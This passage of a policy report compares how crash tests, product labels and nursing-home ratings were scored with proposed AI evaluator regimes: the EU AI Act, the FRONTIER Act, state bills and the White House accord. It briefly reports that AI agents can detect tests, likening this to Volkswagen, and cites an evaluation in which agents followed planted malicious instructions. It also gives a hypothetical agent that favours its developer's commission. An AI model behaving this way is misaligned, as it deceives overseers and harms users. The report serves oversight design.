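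A language model would act as the judge, reading an agent's interactions for risks using a handbook written for the project and a set of scenarios. The researchers plan to test the judge in simulated settings before real ones. They also want to secure the ratings cryptographically, which would make it harder for an agent to display a rating it hadn't earned. The description gives aims and methods but no ratings, so we can't yet tell from it whether the approach works.

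Grading an agent's loyalty to its user is useful because insurers and operators may not care about it. For example, a travel agent program might book its user a $240 hotel room that earns the developer a commission when an equally good room costs $190. The developer would see no problem, and no insurer would receive a claim. A tester that works for users would count the extra $50 against the program.

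Consumer Reports might also get evidence without the developer's consent. People who use a shopping agent could donate their logs, much as Consumer Reports members already answer surveys about their cars. Volunteers wouldn't be typical users, and their logs would contain private information. But a tester could compare the donated logs with results from its own test accounts, and a developer couldn't easily hide a month of poor performance. Passengers who deal with an airline's refund agent have much less to donate, because they see only their side of the conversation.

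Independence from industry doesn't prevent errors. In January 2007 Consumer Reports announced that most of the infant car seats it had tested had failed, some disastrously. NHTSA, which had its own engineers and crash data, examined the tests and found that the side impacts, meant to represent a crash at 38 mph, had been as violent as one at over 70 mph. Consumer Reports withdrew the article within two weeks. In this case a government agency corrected a private tester, just as the insurers' institute had exposed a gap in the government's tests.

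### Updating, gaming and capture

In most of these cases, someone other than the body that issued the score exposed the problem.

| System | Where the evidence came from | What went wrong | Who exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA stars | Its own crash tests | Top scores hid a common danger | IIHS |
| IIHS small-overlap ratings | Its own crash tests | Some cars were strong on only one side | IIHS |
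| Nursing-home stars | Inspections and homes' own reports | Some homes inflated their reports | Academic researchers |
| Workplace product testing before 1988 | Independent laboratories | Rules favoured two testers | A rival laboratory |
| Energy Star before 2011 | Mostly manufacturers' own figures | Fake products got the label | Congress's investigators |

A single regulator score would therefore need outsiders with enough access to challenge it. They needn't be commercial raters, since Congress's investigators challenged Energy Star and academics challenged the star ratings for nursing homes. But the academics needed inspection results and complaints to compare with the ratings.

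IIHS, the private crash tester, has also updated its tests more often than NHTSA. It added tests for side crashes in 2003, roof strength in 2009, small-overlap crashes in 2012 and passenger-side protection in 2017, and introduced tougher versions of two older tests in 2021 and 2022. NHTSA proposed a new angled frontal test in 2015 but left it out of the changes it completed in late 2024. Part of the delay comes from the public accountability that makes an official score attractive, because an agency has to consult on and justify each change. This one comparison doesn't prove that private bodies are always quicker. Raters paid by operators might be slow to adopt a test that most of their clients would fail, whereas IIHS takes no fees from carmakers and its funders pay for injuries.

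Changing tests frequently makes them harder to game, but a product can still behave differently whenever it detects a test. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognized official emissions tests and fully turned on the pollution controls only during those tests. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. AI agents can also sometimes tell that they are being tested, so a regulator that relied only on its own test suite could be misled in the same way. Logs from ordinary use serve the same purpose as the road measurements, provided the operator can't choose which tasks to record.

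The evidence on capture of public agencies is more ambiguous. OSHA's old rules clearly benefited UL and Factory Mutual, and a competitor needed two lawsuits to change them. But lack of money explains part of the delay, and nothing in this history shows that either company corrupted the agency. Energy Star had a different conflict of interest, which shows that an agency can want good scores even if nobody pays it for them. The programme both promoted the label and policed it, and it reported that it had saved Americans more than $19 billion in 2008. Every extra certified model made it look more successful. The EPA's inspector general warned in 2007 that there was no evidence self-certification worked, but outside certification did not become compulsory until more than three years later.

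An official score also depends on politicians who may lose interest in it. The EPA planned in 2025 to end Energy Star. Instead, the EPA and the Department of Energy completed a transition plan for the programme in September 2026, and its supporters were hopeful about the department's ability to run it (Freedman, 2026, *Supporters hopeful as DOE, EPA finalize Energy Star transition plan*). Competing raters wouldn't all disappear after one election, although a new government could repeal the law that gave them access to the logs.

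The quality of the evidence seems to matter more than whether the scorer is public or private. One public body and one private body issue the crash ratings, and both sets of ratings predict deaths because each body does its own measuring. Nursing-home stars and the early Energy Star label were official, but both went wrong when officials accepted numbers from the firms they were judging. Raters of AI agents can't rely on just buying the product and measuring it, as the crash testers do. A rater can pose as a bereaved passenger to see whether an airline's AI agent pays out, but needs the airline's logs to find out whether a supervisor approved the payment.

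## What AI laws and bills require of logs and evaluators

No AI law seems to give a private rater the right to read the logs of an airline's refund agent. The European Union requires some AI systems to keep logs, but it gives access mainly to public authorities. The main bill before the US Congress would give private evaluators wide access to the largest AI developers, but it wouldn't require their agents to keep a common log. Both the EU rules and the US bill leave out most ordinary agents, including the one that paid the $400 refund.

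### When Europe treats an agent as high-risk

The EU AI Act of 2024 applies its logging requirements to "high-risk" systems. It has no separate category for agents, so an agent's status depends on its use. One group of high-risk systems covers products that already need an outside check under EU law, and safety components in those products. An agent that adjusts the dose from an insulin pump would normally belong here. The other group covers a list of sensitive uses, including screening job applicants, judging creditworthiness, deciding who gets public benefits, and some police and border work. A provider can exempt a listed system that poses no significant risk, such as one that only sorts incoming documents, but not one that profiles people.

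Customer service isn't on the list, so the logging rules normally wouldn't apply to the refund agent. The act would mainly require that passengers know they are talking to an AI. If the airline used an agent built on the same model to shortlist cabin crew, that agent would be high-risk. A company that sets a general office agent to rank job applicants can legally become its provider, with all of a provider's duties.

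These duties apply from December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and from August 2, 2028 for products. The EU postponed them from August 2026 and August 2027. Most systems already on sale by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. Agents change often, so the exemption probably won't protect many of them for long, but a provider could still gain by launching a hiring agent in November 2027 instead of January 2028.

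### What Article 12 requires

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. These events must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, help the provider monitor the system after sale, and help the operator monitor it in use. For most systems, the article doesn't specify which fields to log. If a hiring agent reads 500 applications and shortlists 20, one provider might log the criteria and every applicant's score, while another logs only the time of the run, any errors and the final list. Both could argue that they comply, but a rater couldn't compare the two agents from these logs. The draft technical standards discussed earlier leave providers much the same freedom.

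The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. These systems must at least log when each use began and ended, which database they searched, the input that produced a match, and who checked the result. This is the closest thing in the act to a log schema, but it leaves out searches that found no match. A log could therefore meet the minimum without showing how often the system missed someone it should have found. A refund log that records payments but not refusals has the same problem. The act has a good reason to leave out failed searches, though, because storing every face that passed the camera would be a worse intrusion than the search itself.

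Providers and operators must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years, so an authority may be able to study a system's design long after its logs are gone. If an agent's model supplier holds the messages, a software company holds the tool calls and the employer holds the final decisions, each has to keep only its own part, and Article 12 does not require an identifier to link them.

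Public authorities can demand the logs from a provider if they give reasons, but private raters can't. People harmed by an AI system may soon get some of the records through the courts. Under the EU's new product liability rules, which cover software put on the market after December 9, 2026, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. A missing record then counts against the company, as it does when Medicare gives one star to nursing homes whose payroll data can't be verified. But the rules cover death, injury, and damage to property or data, so they wouldn't help a passenger who had lost only a refund.

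### Who checks a European system

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, it must undergo a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the act's requirements. For most of the listed uses, including hiring and credit, the provider does the assessment itself. It reviews its own quality system and documents, signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the product, which allows it to be sold throughout the EU.

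A provider of a biometric system can also assess itself if it has fully applied the official European standards. Otherwise it needs a notified body, the kind of private organization that certified PIP's breast implants. The provider normally chooses and pays the notified body, but a public authority takes that role when the system is for police or immigration officials. AI in regulated products follows the product's existing assessment procedure, which often involves a notified body too.

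Europe therefore has some private evaluators, but they decide whether a system passes rather than compete to grade its conduct. Most providers will never deal with one. Self-assessment resembles the early Energy Star programme, but with much heavier penalties. Breaking the high-risk rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher.

Outside evaluators have a larger role for the most capable general-purpose models, which come under separate rules. Signatories to a voluntary code of practice commit to independent outside testing, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. The European Commission can also test these models or appoint experts to do it. But these evaluators examine models and safeguards, and have no common record of what agents built on those models did in use.

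### What the FRONTIER Act would add

In the United States, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill, comes closest to creating a market of private evaluators. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor it. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was introduced and referred to two House committees on July 23, with no further action by early September. It will lapse if it doesn't become law before this Congress ends in January 2027.

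The bill concerns frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The checks on a developer increase with its size.

| Developer | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | None, but it must publish a report on each new model |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly compliance audit |
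| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Yearly audit and continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |

The yearly audit checks whether a developer has followed its own published safety framework, while an independent verification organization (IVO) judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. This is roughly the difference between a financial auditor and an analyst. The IVO's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, through certain kinds of misuse, unsupervised conduct or loss of control. Two honest IVOs could easily reach different conclusions from the same evidence, because one may expect far more from AI in medicine than the other.

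Each IVO would propose its own benchmarks and methods when it applied for a licence, and a new Under Secretary of Commerce would have to find them adequate. This closely resembles Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets. A developer would need only one IVO, so the public would normally get a single opinion.

### Who picks the IVO

A very large developer would choose its own IVO, because the bill requires it to "retain" a licensed one and doesn't assign one. The developer would also pick its yearly auditor, but the bill itself bars either from having a financial interest in the other and bars payment that depends on the results. For IVOs, the bill leaves conflicts of interest and funding to regulations that the Under Secretary would have to write within 180 days. Those regulations must ensure independence from the AI industry, but they could be stricter or weaker than the rules for auditors.

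A developer could therefore look for the most lenient licensed IVO. Some provisions would make leniency risky for the IVO. It loses its licence if models it verified turn out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings, much as engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' readings, but doesn't have to.

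Another provision makes leniency less risky for an IVO. Nobody could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury resulting from wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove with clear and convincing evidence. A small IVO might refuse the work without some such protection, since one claim could bankrupt it, but the provision also means that a careless IVO risks little more than its licence.

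GAO, Congress's investigative agency, would report to Congress every year on how many IVOs had licences, whether they could meet demand, what kept new ones out and what threatened their independence. The bill also charges large developers a fee, but only to fund a public register of developers. If Congress wanted the government to assign IVOs, a similar fee could pay for them.

### Access without a log

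An IVO could ask for access to any unredacted records, systems and staff it reasonably needed. The developer could impose only narrow security rules, and the IVO's report would have to describe any important limit on its access. The IVO would report at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't get unfavorable findings softened first. The developer could redact the public version. If federal or participating state officials thought it had removed too much, the Under Secretary would review the redactions. METR's report on Anthropic's pace of research had no such review.

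These are stronger access rights than any private evaluator has now, but they cover only records that exist, and the bill doesn't require developers to log what their agents do. That could make the bill's definition of catastrophic risk hard to apply, because part of it covers a model that carries out a cyberattack or a theft "with no meaningful human oversight". Suppose an agent working inside a developer breaks into another company's server. To decide whether a person was overseeing it, the IVO needs to know who approved the action and when. If the developer never recorded approvals, the IVO can't get this information from the developer's records.

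Developers and IVOs would have to keep each report and its supporting materials for at least five years, ten times Europe's minimum for logs. This would preserve only the logs that an IVO had used. The bill also requires machine-readable summaries in the reports that accompany new models, "to facilitate verification of model claims". These reports cover matters such as a model's intended uses, its restrictions and the results of its risk assessments. The Under Secretary could prescribe a common format for them, which would make developers' published results easier to compare but still wouldn't let anyone compare two agents' conduct.

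An IVO's approval would not shield a developer from lawsuits, and the bill doesn't require approval before release. After a bad assessment, the developer has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will fix the problems, and the IVO then gives an opinion on whether the plan is adequate. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the model to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary could then restrict the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for renewable 90-day periods on a full one, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day for disobeying. Since approval only spares developers these consequences, they have less reason to pay for undeserved approval than they would under a law that rewards certificates.

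The bill would rarely apply to the refund agent. To pass the bill's money threshold, the agent would have to pay out more than 2.5 million improper $400 refunds in a single incident.

### What a certificate earns in the states

Some states have moved faster than Congress. Connecticut passed a law this spring creating a multi-year pilot that lets its consumer protection department approve up to five IVOs. A certificate from one of them would help a company in court, AI Frontiers reports, but a victim could still rebut it with evidence. A developer needs to pass with only one IVO, so if it could try them all without disclosing the attempts, it could look for the most lenient.

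California considered a much stronger reward in its bill SB 813, which as first drafted would have protected developers from liability claims if they met standards set by a private organization that the state's attorney general had accredited. AI Frontiers wrote this summer that the bill had failed. But the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from an advocacy group that testified on California's bills, counted SB 813 among the measures that states enacted this year. The version it describes has no liability shield and calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards for IVOs. Both accounts could be right if the shield failed and legislators reused the bill for something milder.

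The Transparency Coalition also lists a companion measure, AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or carrying out an AI audit. The ban could keep out frauds, but depending on how the state defines an audit, it could also stop academics like those who exposed the inflated nursing-home ratings. A state that wants competing raters should therefore exempt people who publish unpaid criticism.

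Illinois's SB 315 instead requires frontier developers to get an independent audit every year and offers no legal protection in return. It also sets rules on the auditor's access and on keeping and publishing the results. Virginia has only asked a commission to study the licensing of IVOs, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

All of these laws have an uncertain future. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order meant to protect AI companies from differing state laws, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime." The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new obligations on frontier developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. Trahan's office says the bill targets the Illinois law, California's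 SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. But the bill would leave states free to regulate how businesses use AI, so a state could apparently still order airlines to keep logs of their refund agents. An evidence standard for ordinary agents may therefore have a better chance in state law than in a federal law about catastrophes.

### A bill from a company it would regulate

Anthropic has drafted its own federal bill, which Politico published in October 2026 after the company circulated it privately. The draft would not require evaluators to hold a licence, The Next Web reported. New evaluators could therefore start work more easily, and no official could favour established ones. Nobody would have the power to remove a bad evaluator, either, and developers would have more evaluators to choose from. Without licences, there would be no official certificate for other laws to reward, and courts would have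 to judge for themselves how much an evaluation was worth.

After a bad result, Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if it first proved to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce act first and defend the order afterwards. Safety advocates called Anthropic's version weaker. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic conceded that this wording was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

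### The White House accord

The leading American companies have meanwhile accepted outside auditors without a law requiring them. On September 29, 2026, President Trump, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and OpenAI's president signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should have internal controls on its frontier models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator that also checks them, and a committee of independent board members that receives everyone's reports.

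Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the accord's message to the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord had no dates until officials met the companies on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company agreed that by December 31, 2026, it would form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to have the board committee meet by then. The deadline for hiring auditors is a month before the deadline for the standards they might check, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

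Even the auditor's job is unclear. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House as saying the auditor will "monitor model safety". These tasks differ, because badly chosen controls could all work as designed and still leave the model dangerous. The published terms also don't settle who qualifies as an auditor, which records the auditor may see, whether its fee may depend on its findings, or whether the public will see its report. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the AI auditors. The question is fair, though Desai's company sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules on who may do the work.

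No company seems to have publicly named an auditor specifically for the accord. Anthropic came closest in October, when it announced that METR would get employee-like access and mentioned the accord's promise of outside auditors or evaluators. It said METR would publish the results of its risk assessments, but didn't call METR, SecureBio or Accenture its accord auditor. It was also in early talks with several other organizations, including Hugging Face.

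Accenture's appointment shows why the missing rules matter. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced on September 18 that Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity to evaluate AI from inside the companies that develop it. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. On the same day, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organizations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). One condition is that an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the developer. Accenture seems to fail that condition, because it and Anthropic announced a joint business group in December 2025 to help companies adopt Anthropic's model,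 Claude. Accenture may still do good technical work, but it would have a lot to lose from a harsh report.

The AI Evaluator Forum also wants each developer to have several evaluators and let them publish how their conclusions differ. None of the laws or bills described here requires this, though it is the part of the split design that would be easiest to start now.

### What governments test themselves

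No government seems to issue a single public score for AI agents. China requires public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register, which is something like an official pass mark, but registration doesn't grade chatbots or measure how an agent behaves over a long task.

Britain and the United States have testing institutes instead. The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, often before release, and publishes research and testing software. A December 2025 report on AI trends drew on its tests of more than 30 models but didn't rank products for buyers. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. Both institutes rely mainly on voluntary agreements for access to unreleased models, so a developer that expected a bad result could in principle withhold its model.

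CAISI came close to publishing a rating in September 2025, when it compared models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with leading American ones. Agents built on one DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. That result helps an airline choose a model, because a fraudster could plant such instructions in a refund request. But it covers only one kind of failure, and CAISI chose which models to compare. CAISI must also defend American AI companies against burdensome foreign rules, which gives it a conflict of interest a little like Energy Star's.

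More American testing now happens in private. An executive order of June 2, 2026 led to a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), a database entry whose machine-written summary no editor had yet reviewed, lists classified benchmarking of models among the order's measures. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) called the review a confidential process and urged the president to publish the framework. The letter asks for the rules, not the test results. That seems reasonable, because a government has good reason to hide how well a model can help design a toxin but much less reason to hide how it chooses which models to test.

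These institutes could not start grading every agent right away, even if a legislature asked them to. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that it is still very hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Private raters have the same problem.

The table compares who does what under each arrangement. "Evidence" here means choosing which records or tests the judgement is based on. The payment entries assume that whoever hires an evaluator pays it, unless the rules provide otherwise.

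| Arrangement | Who sets the evidence | Who judges | Who pays | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most listed uses | The provider, within Article 12's general aims | The provider | The provider | CE mark and access to the EU market |
| EU AI Act, some biometric systems and products | The provider, with minimum log fields for remote biometric identification | A notified body, usually chosen by the provider | The provider | CE mark and access to the EU market |
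| FRONTIER Act (pending) | The IVO, under a plan that the Under Secretary approves | An IVO and a yearly auditor, both chosen by the developer | The developer | Corrective action and possible emergency orders, but no liability shield |
| Connecticut pilot | Mostly the IVO | One of up to five approved IVOs | Typically the developer | Help in court, short of a full shield |
| California SB 813, as first drafted | An accredited private organization | The same organization | Typically the developer | A liability shield |
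| Illinois SB 315 | The state sets access rules, and the developer writes the safety framework | An independent auditor | The developer | Published audit results |
| Anthropic's draft bill | No licensing body | Unlicensed evaluators | The developer | No official certificate; the government must go to court to block a model |
| White House accord | Undefined | An auditor or evaluator hired by the company | The company | A report to the company's board committee |
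| UK and US testing institutes | The institute, within the access that developers grant | The institute | Taxpayers | Advice and some published findings, but no overall score |
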